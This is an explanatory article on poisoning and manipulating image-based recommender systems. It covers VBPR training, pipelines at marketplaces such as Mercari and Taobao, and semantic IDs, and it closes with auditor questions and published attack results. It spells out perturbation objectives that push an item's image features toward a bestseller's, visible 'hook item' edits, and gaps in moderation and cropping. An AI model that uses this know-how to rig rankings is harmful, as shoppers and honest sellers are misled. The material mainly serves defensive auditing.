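# Data poisoning through item images uploaded to recommendation platforms

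## How recommenders use item images, and what counts as poisoning them

Recommender systems choose which products, videos or posts a platform shows each user, and in what order. On large marketplaces and content platforms, most of the pictures come from outside the company. Sellers upload product photos, creators upload thumbnails, and buyers attach snapshots to reviews. Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* that platforms rely on outside images because a catalogue can hold millions of items, which a platform can hardly photograph itself. A visually-aware recommender ranks items partly by their images. Whoever uploads an image therefore supplies some of the evidence for the item's ranking, and usually earns more when the item ranks higher.

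Data poisoning means corrupting the data from which a machine-learning model learns. With item images, an attacker uploads pictures hoping to change how a recommender trained on them ranks items. Much of the research published as data poisoning instead studies what happens when an already trained model reads a corrupted picture. The two cases differ in how far the damage spreads and what it takes to undo it. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what a recommender learns and how it uses images.

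### Learning from clicks

Most recommenders learn from interaction data, the record of which users clicked, bought or rated which items. Clicks and purchases are plentiful because servers log them automatically, but Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) explain in *BPR* that they provide only positive examples. If a customer buys the grey boots and not the brown ones, the log doesn't show whether she disliked the brown ones or never saw them. If the shop trains a model to output 1 for every purchase and 0 for everything else, the items that the model must rank later are all labelled 0. A model flexible enough to fit its data perfectly would score them all at 0 and could not rank them.

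Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), the method they proposed, learns from pairs of items instead. If a user bought item *i* and not item *j*, BPR assumes that she prefers *i* to *j* and adjusts the model so that *i* scores higher for her. It assumes nothing about two items she bought or two she didn't buy. The scores can come from matrix factorisation, which gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, called factors. To predict how much a user will like an item, the model multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The factors are learned in training, so nobody has to decide beforehand what they stand for.

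An item's factors can only come from its interactions, and a cold item has no interactions yet. *VBPR* (He and McAuley, 2015) uses a slightly looser definition, counting items with fewer than five interactions as cold. Such items made up around 60% of the test set in its Amazon clothing data and 80% on Tradesy.com, a second-hand clothing site where many things sell only once. The paper measures how often a model scores an item that a user chose above one that the user did not, so guessing gives 0.5. On cold items, BPR with matrix factorisation scored 0.53 for Amazon women's clothing and 0.52 for Tradesy. Adding images raised those figures to 0.68 and 0.76. The gain was smaller for mobile phones and accessories (0.53 to 0.61), where looks presumably matter less. So a platform that stops using images to protect itself loses accuracy on cold items, and the loss is greatest where new stock matters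 most.

### From pixels to a score

A recommender usually works with a feature vector, a long list of numbers computed from an image, rather than with the pixels themselves. An image encoder, a neural network already trained on other pictures, produces this vector. The encoder that He and McAuley used was trained on 1.2 million general photographs, and they took 4,096 numbers from one of its last layers. Those numbers describe the picture well enough to tell a sandal from a coat, but they weren't designed for shopping. The recommender therefore learns a matrix that reduces them to a few dimensions relevant to shoppers' tastes.

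Their model, Visual Bayesian Personalized Ranking (VBPR), is the one that most attack papers test first. In the form that Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, use, the score of item *i* for user *u* is

$$\hat{x}_{u,i} = \alpha + \beta_u + \beta_i + \gamma_u^{\top}\gamma_i + \theta_u^{\top}(\mathbf{E}f_i)$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | a constant added to every score | training |
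| $\beta_u$, $\beta_i$ | biases: how high the user's scores and the item's scores run in general | training |
| $\gamma_u$, $\gamma_i$ | the user's and the item's non-visual factors | training |
| $\theta_u$ | the user's visual taste, one number per visual dimension | training |
| $\mathbf{E}$ | the matrix that projects a feature vector onto those visual dimensions | training |
| $f_i$ | the feature vector of the item's image | the image encoder |

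The symbol $\top$ marks the multiply-and-add operation described above. Liu and Larson leave out one term from He and McAuley's original formula, a visual bias that reflects how much users in general like an item's appearance.

For any one user, $\alpha$ and $\beta_u$ are the same for every item, so they don't affect the order. A cold item has no purchases from which to learn a useful $\beta_i$ or $\gamma_i$, which leaves the last term to determine its rank. The platform learns the user's taste and the matrix in that term, but the feature vector depends on an image file that the seller picked.

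Training sets all the parameters together, written $\Theta$, by minimising

$$\sum_{(u,i,j)} -\ln \sigma(\hat{x}_{u,i}-\hat{x}_{u,j}) \;+\; \lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert^2$$

The sum runs over triples of a user, an item she chose and an item she did not. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference between the two items' scores into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the model's probability that she prefers *i*. The loss falls as the chosen item's score rises relative to the other's. It is about 0.13 when the chosen item leads by 2, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. The term with $\lambda$ penalises large parameters to keep the model from memorising its data.

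Newer systems keep much of this arrangement. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes short-video recommenders in which frozen encoders (ones that no longer change) process the cover, title and frames of a new upload, and a trained network maps the result to an item vector. *VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) attacks a system in which a large language model makes the recommendations, and a trainable "projector" converts the output of a frozen image encoder into a form the language model can process alongside text. One exception is DVBPR, which trains its image encoder together with the rest of the recommender, so a poisoned image can affect many more parameters.

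### Being trained on an image, and only reading it

The training step for the matrix $\mathbf{E}$ shows how a picture gets into a model. For each triple, He and McAuley's procedure changes the matrix like this, with $\eta$ as the step size and $\lambda_{\mathbf{E}}$ as a penalty weight for this matrix alone:

$$\mathbf{E} \leftarrow \mathbf{E} + \eta\left(\sigma(\hat{x}_{u,j}-\hat{x}_{u,i})\,\theta_u(f_i-f_j)^{\top} - \lambda_{\mathbf{E}}\mathbf{E}\right)$$

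The update uses both feature vectors, so a corrupted image behind either one changes how the matrix is adjusted, and every item in the catalogue shares that matrix. Even an image that nobody clicks can have some effect, because training also uses items that users did not choose.

Unlike training, scoring leaves the model's parameters fixed. The model takes a feature vector and outputs a score. Cohen and colleagues note that altering one item's image therefore changes no other item's score. Other items may drop in the ranking if the altered item overtakes them, but restoring the original image restores the ranking.

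From here on, poisoning means corrupting the data on which a model trains, so that its learned parameters change. Scoring-time manipulation means changing an image so that an already trained model ranks its item differently. The attacker faces a different problem in each. In scoring-time manipulation they look for an image $X'$ that maximises the item's exposure $R$ under fixed parameters, $\max_{X'} R(X';\Theta)$. In poisoning they choose harmful data $D'$ to mix with the honest data $D$, and must allow for the training run that follows:

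$$\max_{D'} R(\Theta^{*}) \quad\text{where}\quad \Theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\Theta}\mathcal{L}(\Theta;\,D\cup D')$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the platform's own training loss. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) defines poisoning in this nested form. This problem is harder because the attacker rarely knows $D$ and has to guess how training will go.

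The literature does not apply this distinction consistently. Liu and Larson call their method an "item representation attack" and state that it is distinct from poisoning. Their cold items take no part in training. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) list "image poisoning attack" among the keywords of *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion*, but their experiment trains the recommenders on uncorrupted images and swaps in the altered ones afterwards, which is scoring-time manipulation. The 2024 survey still classifies it as data poisoning, which contradicts the survey's own definition.

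*Manipulating Visually-aware Federated Recommender Systems and Its Countermeasures* (Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same phrase literally. It studies federated recommenders, which train across many users' devices while the personal data stay on those devices, and its attacker keeps modifying the uploaded image during training. Guan and colleagues provide another clear case, in which the attacker controls some user accounts, and the reviews and images from those accounts enter the data for further training. They check what the other users see only after that.

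A paper's title or keywords are a poor guide to whether its attack counts as poisoning. A better test is whether the model had trained on the corrupted images before anyone measured the result. Live platforms complicate this test because they retrain their models. An image that a seller uploads to fool this week's model may well be in next week's training data, along with any real clicks the extra exposure brought. An experiment with a frozen model does not show what would happen after retraining.

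### Perturbations, visible edits and fake accounts

An attacker can alter a picture in two broad ways to move its feature vector. One is a perturbation, a small change to pixel values computed to move the feature vector while the picture looks much the same. This works because encoders can react strongly to patterns that people hardly notice. Typically the attacker caps how far any pixel may change, then searches within that cap for the change that brings the feature vector closest to some goal, such as a bestseller's feature vector. Perturbations vary widely in how visible they are. Chen and colleagues criticise Liu and Larson's images as visibly distorted, though Liu and Larson had already argued that no large platform could inspect every upload by hand.

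A packaging edit is a visible change to a cover image, title or hashtags that leaves the product or video itself unchanged, such as adding a caption or sticker to the thumbnail. Honest sellers make these edits all the time, which makes them awkward to forbid.

The older method of attack doesn't involve images. The attacker opens fake user accounts and uses them to inject clicks, ratings or reviews. This is poisoning in the full sense, because the fake interactions go into the training data. Researchers have studied it since the early 2000s, at first under the name "shilling". According to the 2024 survey, early attacks followed fixed patterns. In the "bandwagon" attack, for example, fake users interact with popular items as well as the target, so that the model associates them. Defenders learned to spot these patterns, and attackers moved on to profiles that an algorithm tunes to resemble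 real users. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) adds convincing review text, which a multimodal foundation model generates for each fake profile. Experiments often give the attacker a number of accounts equal to 1% of the original dataset, which would be expensive in reality, according to the survey.

The sources seem to disagree about whether fake accounts work on cold items. Cohen and colleagues say they can be highly effective. Wang and colleagues say in their short-video study that cold items have no interactions to poison, so the more immediate threat is to their content. The disagreement is mostly about who the attacker is. The creator in the short-video study controls only their own account, so they can manipulate only the image and title. Someone with a few hundred accounts can manufacture an interaction history for a new item, and the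 model then no longer treats it as cold.

### What attackers want, and how researchers count it

The most common aim is to promote an item by moving it higher in other users' recommendation lists. The attacker may want everyone to see the item, or only a group likely to buy it. Another aim is to demote a rival's item. The 2024 survey also describes attacks meant to make recommendations worse in general, and suggests that the platform's competitors are the likely attackers.

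Images serve some of these aims better than others. Sellers normally control only the pictures on their own listings. By manipulating these at scoring time, they can overtake a rival, but they can't lower the rival's score unless the platform also counts customers' photos towards it. Demoting a particular competitor or doing general damage otherwise requires poisoning or breaking into someone else's account. It is therefore unsurprising that nearly all the work on item images is about promotion.

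The usual measure of success is the hit rate, the share of users who see a given item among their top *k* recommendations:

$$\mathrm{HR}_i@k = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U} H_{u,i}@k$$

where $U$ is the set of users and $H_{u,i}@k$ is 1 if item *i* is in user *u*'s top *k* and 0 if it is not. Small numbers can hide large audiences. Liu and Larson's Amazon Men dataset, drawn from men's clothing on Amazon, has 34,244 users, so a rise of 0.01 in the top-5 hit rate means that about 340 more people see the item.

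Large percentages can make small effects look bigger. Chen and colleagues report a 57% improvement in one test, where the hit rate rose from 0.0095 to 0.0149. Among 8,787 users, that is about 47 more people per promoted item.

Comparing hit rates across papers takes some care because both the name and the calculation vary. Chen and colleagues call the measure "exposure rate", and the short-video study calls it "reach". The value of *k* ranges from 5 in some experiments to 500 in the short-video study, though few people scroll that far. Liu and Larson rank each cold item among about a thousand candidates that a first model has already picked to suit the user, whereas Chen and colleagues rank the whole catalogue. In poisoning experiments, the hit rate also depends on whose lists are counted. Guan and colleagues rightly exclude the accounts that the attacker controls, since an item earns nothing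 from being recommended to fake users.

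## Following an uploaded image from the upload form to the model's weights

When a seller uploads a picture, the platform resizes it, checks it against its photo rules and stores it. An image encoder turns the stored copy into a feature vector, which the recommender's training jobs may read days or weeks later. Engineers at Mercari, Taobao, Walmart and Pinterest have described parts of this process in their own systems. They write about accuracy and speed and say little about attackers, but readers can infer from their descriptions who can change what, and when.

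### Who can put a picture on a listing

On a second-hand marketplace, a listing usually has one owner, who takes the photos and uploads them through a form. On a large shop, several merchants can contribute to the same listing. If ten merchants sell the same kettle on Amazon, they share one product page, which Amazon's seller help page *Get to Know the Product Detail Page* calls "a shared space". Anyone who lists an offer for the kettle can submit corrections to its title, description or images, and Amazon decides which submissions shoppers see. Merchants on a professional plan can also send changes in bulk, through inventory files or a software interface.

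A merchant can propose a new picture for a page that someone else created. Amazon has announced on its seller forum that it gives priority to the brand owner's images and uses other sellers' images only where a required one is missing. Each page needs at least three images: the product on a white background, the product in an environment, and a picture with information such as dimensions. The rule gives some protection to brands that supply all three, but it also makes a stolen brand-owner account more useful to an attacker than a stolen ordinary one, because its pictures take precedence.

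In a reply to the announcement, one seller said that somebody had changed a main image to show a bundle that never existed, and that getting the picture changed back took a long fight. This is a single anecdote about a misleading photo, but an attacker would need the same access to upload a perturbed one.

Amazon also edits listings itself. A tool launched in February 2026 lets registered brand owners review these edits, according to the forum moderator Dougal_Amazon in *Engage With Amazon*. Sellers complained in the replies that changes had gone live without notice on the day Amazon suggested them. The tool covers only Amazon's own edits, so a brand owner worried about a co-seller's photo needs some other alert.

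Many merchants send a product feed instead of using an upload form. The feed is a file with one row per product, and it gives each image only as a web address. According to Google's *Image link* help page, Google's crawler fetches the pictures for shopping listings from these addresses. Whoever runs the web server can replace a picture without logging in to Google, and so can an outside agency that manages the merchant's feed. Google says a new picture can take up to six weeks to appear if the address stays the same, but about three days if the merchant supplies a new address. The picture that Google holds may therefore differ from the one on the merchant's server for some weeks.

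Whether buyers' review photos reach a model depends on the platform. The encoders at Mercari and at Taobao's food-delivery service learned from listing photos and merchants' uploads, so review photos could not reach them directly. Review photos can reach a recommender that trains on reviews, such as the one Guan and colleagues attacked.

### From the stored file to a feature vector

Software usually alters a seller's image before it reaches the encoder. The survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes the usual steps, which are decoding the image into red, green and blue values and resizing it to fit the encoder. Mercari's encoder takes 256 × 256 pixels, so a photo of 1500 × 1500 pixels, the size that Google recommends to merchants, would lose about 97% of its pixels. This re-encoding also destroys some perturbations, although platforms do it for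 other reasons.

According to the survey, many researchers use Amazon datasets that come with precomputed feature vectors. An experiment that starts from those vectors skips uploading, resizing and moderation, so it can't show whether a corrupted picture would survive those steps.

Moderation mostly concerns what a shopper would see. Google rejects main images with promotional text, watermarks, borders or placeholder graphics, and it can remove some overlays automatically or crop the picture to frame the product better. These rules catch many packaging edits in a shopping feed, where the word "Best" across a photo is enough for disapproval. They don't catch a perturbation because none of them applies to the feature vector.

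Some platforms process the picture further. *VL-CLIP* (Giahi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes Walmart's system, which serves tens of millions of items. The system first removes duplicates by comparing perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that stay the same when an image is resized or compressed. An object detector then looks for the product type named in the item's metadata (e.g. "handbag") and crops the picture to that region. If the detector's confidence is too low, the system keeps the whole picture.

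That fallback makes sense for accuracy, since a bad crop could cut off the product. But it also means that a picture goes to the encoder uncropped when the detector can't find the named product in it. A platform more wary of uploads would also send that picture to a person for review. The crop also depends on the product type, which is given as text, so if sellers supply it, they can influence which part of their picture the encoder processes.

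The platform then computes the feature vector and stores it. *Improving Visual Recommendation on E-commerce Platforms Using Vision-Language Models* (Yada, Akiyama and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mercari, a Japanese marketplace with more than 20 million monthly users, does this. When somebody lists an item, a background process runs the encoder, shortens the result from 768 numbers to 128 and puts it in a searchable store. When a shopper opens a product page, the system looks up that product's vector and finds the items with the nearest vectors. It drops items whose prices are far from the product's and favours those in similar categories. These last two steps limit the effect of a corrupted vector. For example, a cheap phone case whose vector resembles a designer handbag's would probably be dropped because of its price.

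Taobao Shangou, Alibaba's food-delivery platform, works in a similar way for over 200 million daily users. *GALA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform computes vectors offline and looks them up when a customer opens the app, because running a large encoder for each request would take too long. A daily job handles new and updated shops, and 99.975% of candidate shops have a vector. *Visual Product Graph* (2025) describes a one-time job at Pinterest that filled a data store with about a billion entries for whole images and the objects in them, and a real-time system that adds new images.

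For anyone cleaning up after an attack, the important copy is the stored vector. Deleting the picture changes no recommendation until some job deletes or recomputes the vector. Pinterest's advertising system shows how long that might take. Its vectors represent whole ads and users, but a platform could store image vectors by the same rules. As *Decoupled Entity Representation Learning for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025) explains, if an ad gets no new vector on a given day, the system carries over the old one. One of its options blends each new vector with the existing average:

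$$E_{\text{agg}}(t) = w\,E_{\text{agg}}(t-1) + (1-w)\,E_{\text{daily}}(t)$$

If $w$ is 0.8, a corrupted vector that lasts one day makes up 20% of the stored value that day and about 4% a week later. The averaging reduces the effect of a sudden change but also slows the recovery.

| Stage | Who can change the picture or its vector | What platforms usually check |
|---|---|---|
| Upload form or seller interface | The seller, co-sellers on a shared page, the platform, the holder of a stolen account | Login, permissions, whose image takes priority |
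| Product feed | The merchant, the feed supplier, whoever runs the image server | Whether the address works, file format and size |
| Review photo | Buyers, including fake accounts | The platform's review rules |
| Re-encoding and cropping | The platform's software, with item metadata sometimes guiding the crop | Whether the file opens, whether the detector finds a product |
| Moderation | The platform, through automatic fixes | Overlays, borders, placeholders |
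| File storage | The platform, and for feeds whoever can replace the original | Whether the address has changed |
| Feature extraction and feature store | The platform's own jobs | Coverage and freshness |
| Training jobs | The platform's engineers, who select from what sellers and buyers supplied | Data quality and the model's accuracy |

Outsiders can't normally write to the last two stages directly. They reach them by supplying a file that the earlier stages accept.

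### One training step in the ranker

A ranker puts candidate items in order, and its training teaches it how much each part of a feature vector is worth. Taobao Shangou trains its ranker on 42 billion examples from two months of logs. A small learned component, called a gate, decides how far to rely on a shop's history and how far on its images and text:

$$h_f = g\,h_{\text{id}} + (1-g)\,h_m$$

Here $h_{\text{id}}$ comes from the history, $h_m$ comes from the images and text, and $g$ is a number between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues designed the gate so that $g$ is high for popular shops and low for new ones. As in VBPR, images have the most influence on items for which the platform has the least data.

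The update rule for VBPR's projection matrix $\mathbf{E}$ is simple enough to work through by hand. The example model has one visual dimension and feature vectors of two numbers. The user's visual taste is fixed at 1. The projection starts at (1, 0), so the second feature initially has no effect on the model's scores. The learning rate is 0.1 and every other term is zero. The user has bought the attacker's item, and training pairs it with a rival item she didn't buy, whose features are (0.5, 0.1).

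With a clean image, the attacker's item has features (0.2, 0.1). It scores 0.2 and the rival scores 0.5. The update multiplies the learning rate by $\sigma(0.5-0.2)$, which is about 0.574, and by the difference between the two feature vectors:

$$\mathbf{E}_{\text{clean}} = (1,\,0) + 0.1 \times 0.574 \times (-0.3,\;0) \approx (0.983,\;0)$$

Now give the attacker's item a corrupted image with features (0.2, 0.9). Its score is still 0.2, because the second weight is zero, but the difference from the rival is larger:

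$$\mathbf{E}_{\text{corrupted}} = (1,\,0) + 0.1 \times 0.574 \times (-0.3,\;0.8) \approx (0.983,\;0.046)$$

The second weight has risen from 0 to about 0.046, and the model uses it to score every item in the catalogue. An unrelated item with features (0.4, 0.6) scores 0.393 after training on the clean image and 0.421 after training on the corrupted one. Any item with a positive second feature also gains, including others that the attacker may be selling.

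Before the update, the corrupted image received exactly the same score as the clean one. It would therefore have been useless for manipulating results at scoring time, and a test on the frozen model would have shown no effect.

The effect depends on the user's purchase as well as the image. If she instead buys the rival and training samples the corrupted item as the one she didn't choose, the same arithmetic moves the second weight to about −0.034, and items with that feature score lower. Uploading strange images for items that nobody buys could therefore work against the attacker.

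A single pair also has very little effect. After the corrupted update, the attacker's item scores 0.238 and the rival 0.496. Real training uses millions or billions of examples, most of them honest, and many will push the weight back towards the value that fits shoppers' real tastes. The lasting effect depends on how many honest examples involve the same feature, so a feature that is rare in honest images should be the easiest to hijack.

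### Fine-tuning the image encoder

The encoder in that example stayed fixed. Many platforms now adapt the encoder to their own catalogue, so a seller's pictures can change how it processes everyone else's.

Mercari took SigLIP, a model trained on general web images and their captions, and fine-tuned it on one million pairs of product photos and titles. For each pair, training moves the photo's vector closer to the vector of its own title and away from those of other titles in the same batch. Sellers control both the photo and the title. If enough of them use the word "leather" in titles for photos of plastic items, the encoder will start to place photos of plastic near titles that mention leather.

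A given listing had roughly a 1 in 850 chance of entering that training set. Mercari had about 853 million listings from April to July 2024. It excluded "reserved" ones, whose titles often serve as messages to a particular buyer, and sampled one million from the rest. An attacker with a thousand listings could therefore expect about one to be included, making up a millionth of the training data. But every new listing gets a vector in the live store, so a corrupted picture at Mercari is almost certain to influence its own item's placement, though very unlikely to influence the encoder.

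Yada and colleagues also used 20 million product vectors to fit the step that shortens the vectors. This step therefore also learns from sellers' images, though one vector in 20 million has almost no effect on it.

Taobao Shangou trained its encoder on 8 million image-text pairs that merchants had uploaded and 14 million combinations of a search query, an image and a text. For the second set, engineers took each shop's ten most common queries and five most purchased items. Because they selected items by sales rather than at random, as Mercari did, an attacker who can create real or fake sales has a better chance of getting a chosen image into the training data.

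A later stage at Taobao Shangou mixes image and purchase data further. A language model is trained to predict which shop a customer will order from next, and the training adjusts the shops' vectors too. Engineers then freeze the vectors and pass them to the ranker. By then a vector reflects what customers bought as well as what the merchant uploaded, so restoring the old photo wouldn't necessarily bring back the old vector.

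### Semantic IDs

Some recommenders now convert the feature vector into a semantic ID, a short sequence of codes derived from the item's content. Two similar dresses may share their first two codes and differ only in the third, so the model can apply what it learned about one to the other. An ordinary item number, such as 48213, contains no information about the product. Li, Salah and colleagues (2026), in *IDs That Mean Something*, list Google, Kuaishou and Meta among the companies that use semantic IDs in ranking. *Tokens are All You Need* (2026) reports adding them to the home-page and watch-page ranking of a video service.

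The most common way to build these IDs is residual quantisation. A program compares the vector with a list of reference vectors, called a codebook, and records the number of the nearest one. It subtracts that reference vector, compares what is left with a second codebook, and so on. Three codebooks of 128 entries each allow about 2.1 million different IDs. According to *When Text-as-Vision Meets Semantic IDs in Generative Recommendation* (2026), most methods encode an item's picture and description separately and scale the two vectors to a common size before producing the ID.

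This kind of rounding makes some items sensitive to tiny changes. In a simple example, each vector is a single number, the first codebook contains 0 and 1, and the second contains −0.2 and 0.2. An item at 0.49 is nearest to 0, which leaves 0.49, so its ID is (0, 0.2). Shifting the item by 0.02, to 0.51, changes both codes, because it is now nearest to 1, which leaves −0.49, and its ID becomes (1, −0.2).

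Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Semantic IDs*, measured how often this happens with text. They reordered the fields in product descriptions from three Amazon categories, for instance by moving the title from after the description to before it. This is a milder change than rewording because it keeps every word. In 99.57% of cases, the text encoder still placed the reordered description closest to its own original. Even so, the exact ID changed for 38.4% of items on average across eight ways of building the IDs. The figure ranged from 14.0% to 73.5% depending on the method and the category.

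The result makes one part of an image attack plausible. The codebooks work on vectors from any source, so a perturbation that moves an image's vector as far as reordering moved the text's vector could also change the ID. The result doesn't show that a perturbation to a real image would still move its vector that far after resizing. In a system that combines images and text, the image affects only part of the vector.

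The closest evidence for product images comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PaletteID*. They added random noise to the vectors of Taobao items, whose features cover both text and pictures, and recomputed the IDs. The IDs became much less stable as the noise grew, and the later codes changed most. However, they changed the vectors directly and did not alter any pictures. They also used random noise, while an attacker would choose which direction to move the vector, so an attack that moved it equally far could have a larger effect.

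A different ID isn't necessarily a better one. In the order test, 63.2% to 97.6% of an item's nearest neighbours by ID stayed the same, so many of the changed IDs still meant roughly the same thing. In recommenders that generate the next item's ID code by code, an item with an unfamiliar ID may hardly ever be recommended. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?*, tested one such system, TIGER, on items that appeared only after training. On a dataset of beauty products, TIGER's top 20 recommendations contained a correct item in 1.3% of tests for familiar items and 0.02% for new ones. On data from the retailer Sephora, the figures were 34% and zero.

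*A Reproducibility Study of Cold-Start Recommendation in Generative Recommenders* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to how such systems build an ID, which favours code sequences that were frequent in training. A random change to a new item's codes would probably keep it out of the recommendations. To promote the item, the attacker would have to give it a sequence that the model already favours, such as a bestseller's. A ranker that uses the codes as just one of its inputs may be easier to influence, because it scores every candidate it receives.

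If an item is given the wrong codes, the damage can spread to other items during training, because all items with the same code share the parameters that the model learns for that code. Clicks on a phone case with handbag codes, for example, would adjust the parameters for handbags.

No published experiment seems to have tested this with altered pictures. *AlignPoison* (2026) poisons a recommender that uses semantic IDs, but it does so by injecting interaction histories, and it leaves the items' descriptions and the program that assigns those IDs unchanged.

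A photo's effect on an item's ID also depends on when the platform recomputes IDs. *Omni-SID* (2026) distinguishes a fixed catalogue, in which each item keeps its stored ID, from a rebuilt one, in which the program encodes the items again. In a fixed catalogue, swapping the photo later does not change the ID, but a photo that was corrupted at first listing still determines the ID after the seller removes the photo. Rebuilding corrects this, but it also means that later swaps can affect the ID. Li and colleagues list the stability of IDs in a changing catalogue as an open problem in the field.

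### The clicks that a promoted item collects

A corrupted image can also change a model that never trains on it. If the image raises an item's ranking at scoring time, more people see the item and some click on it. These real clicks from honest accounts go into the next round of training data. The model then learns a bias and non-visual factors for the item, which remain after the seller restores the original picture.

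An item may need only a few clicks to stop being cold. On the Amazon Men data, a 0.01 rise in hit rate brings the item roughly 340 more people. If 2% of them click, it gains about seven interactions, enough that He and McAuley would no longer count it as cold.

Live tests leave little doubt about the first half of this loop, that changing the vectors changes what people click. When Mercari replaced its encoder, clicks on "visually similar items" rose by 50% and the purchase rate from those recommendations rose by 14%. Walmart's new image and text vectors raised its click-through rate by 18.6%. Both changes were meant to improve recommendations, not manipulate them.

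The second half is less certain, because the loop could also correct itself. A perturbation changes the encoder's output but not shoppers' tastes. If people see the item and ignore it, a platform that logs what it displayed has new evidence that they don't want it. Taobao Shangou trains on logs of this kind. However, people tend to click items near the top of a list, and a packaging edit might attract shoppers as well as change the encoder's output.

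No study appears to have followed a corrupted image through promotion, real clicks and retraining, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown. *CoSimRec* (2026), the closest study, simulates a recommender that keeps learning from its own rankings. It measures whether promotion by coordinated accounts, rather than by corrupted images, carries over to what other users see and how they respond.

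The training window determines how long promoted clicks would last. A ranker retrained from scratch on the latest two months of logs loses them after two months, but Liu and colleagues note that most industrial models based on item histories train on several years of data. At Taobao Shangou, the clicks could also bring the picture into training, since the encoder learns from images selected partly on the basis of purchases.

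### Questions for an auditor

- **Who can change the main image of an existing listing?** The list should include co-sellers, feed agencies, the platform's own editing tools and whoever runs the merchant's image server.
- **Does the listing's owner get an alert when somebody else changes the image?** The alert should cover changes by other sellers as well as by the platform.
- **Which copy of the picture does the encoder receive?** Moderators may have approved a different size or crop, or an earlier version.
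- **What happens when an automatic step fails?** If a detector can't find the product in the photo, the picture may continue unflagged. When two photos match as duplicates, somebody should know which one the system keeps.
- **Do review photos enter any model, and with what weight?**
- **When does the platform recompute a feature vector?** Ask about edits and deletions as well as new listings, and about averaging or carrying over old vectors.
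- **Do training jobs use the vector from the time of the click or the current one?** With the older vector, a corrupted image stays in the training data after the seller replaces it. With the current one, a new image becomes attached to all the item's past sales.
- **Which models train on sellers' images?** Check the ranker, the encoder, any multimodal language model, the semantic-ID codebooks and smaller steps such as the one that shortens vectors.
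- **How does a picture get into the encoder's training set?** Random sampling makes entry hard to arrange. Selection by sales gives an attacker something to aim at.
- **If the platform uses semantic IDs, when do they change?** Find out how many items change their codes at each rebuild, and whether anyone looks at a new item that lands among bestsellers.
- **Can the platform separate the clicks an item received while it had a corrupted image?** This requires a log of which picture was live at each moment.
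- **How far back does each training job reach?** The longest window sets the minimum time for which promoted clicks can go on influencing a model if nobody removes them.

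## What a corrupted image does when the model only reads it

A platform should measure its exposure to scoring-time manipulation first, because the test needs no retraining and no live traffic. Engineers can take a copy of the ranker, replace one item's picture, recompute that item's feature vector and count how many users now get the item among their top results. Researchers have run this experiment on public datasets since about 2020. Studies from before 2025 use older encoders than companies such as Mercari now run, so their hit rates don't predict results on current systems, but they still show how the attacks work and where they fail. Later studies gave the attacker less knowledge of the system, and the newest ones attack recommenders built on language models.

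### Moving an image towards a bestseller

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Liu and Larson. They took 1,000 cold items from each of two datasets, Amazon Men and Tradesy.com, and kept them out of training. A BPR model that ignores images then picked 1,000 candidates for each user. They added one cold item to this shortlist, along with one "ordinary" item that the user had chosen but the researchers had held back for testing. A visually-aware model ranked all 1,002, once with the cold item's original photo and once with an altered one.

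Corrupted images were tested on three rankers, AlexRank, VBPR and DVBPR. AlexRank compares only photos, and favours items whose feature vectors are close to those of the user's past purchases. DVBPR scores an item from its photo alone.

The three attacks differ in what the attacker has to know. In the insider attack, the attacker has the trained model, including every user's visual taste. They look for a perturbation $\delta$ that raises the item's total score over all users. For VBPR this means

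$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{u\in U}\theta_u^{\top}\mathbf{E}\,\Phi(X+\delta)\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

where $X$ is the original photo, $\Phi$ is the image encoder, and no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Liu and Larson don't consider this attacker realistic. They include the attack to find out how bad things could get.

The expert attack needs only the encoder and a photo of something that sells well, which they call the hook item. The attacker moves the product's feature vector as close as possible to the hook's:

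$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\Phi(X+\delta)-\Phi(X_{\text{hook}})\rVert_2$$

A ranker that gives the hook's vector a high score should also give a high score to any item with nearly the same vector. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about individual users, because the hook's sales already reflect what many of them like.

The semantic attack requires no model at all. The attacker pastes a picture of the hook item beside the product and adds a caption suggesting that the two go well together. This is a packaging edit that anyone with photo software can make. (In a more recent version of the idea, Wang and colleagues choose captions, stickers and crops for video covers so that the effect survives re-encoding.)

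On Amazon Men the hook was a pair of Levi's 501 jeans, and on Tradesy.com it was a grey coat. Each had more interactions than any other item in its training data. The top-5 hit rates were:

| Dataset | Ranker | Original photo | Insider | Expert | Semantic | Ordinary item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men | AlexRank | 0.0011 | 0.8296 | 0.0036 | 0.0017 | 0.0187 |
| Amazon Men | VBPR | 0.0017 | 0.2678 | 0.0150 | 0.0027 | 0.0191 |
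| Amazon Men | DVBPR | 0.0010 | 0.7211 | 0.0646 | 0.0181 | 0.0195 |
| Tradesy.com | AlexRank | 0.0003 | 0.9399 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 | 0.0338 |
| Tradesy.com | VBPR | 0.0022 | 0.0783 | 0.0048 | 0.0048 | 0.0241 |
| Tradesy.com | DVBPR | 0.0011 | 0.2711 | 0.0384 | 0.0005 | 0.0234 |

For DVBPR on Amazon Men, the average cold item appears in the top five for about 34 users before any attack. The insider attack raises that to about 24,700 users, the expert attack to 2,200 and the semantic attack to 620. The last column shows how often the system finds something the user really wanted, measured before any attack. A randomly chosen cold item appears more than three times as often as that under the expert attack, and nearly as often under the semantic attack, which pastes in a picture of jeans.

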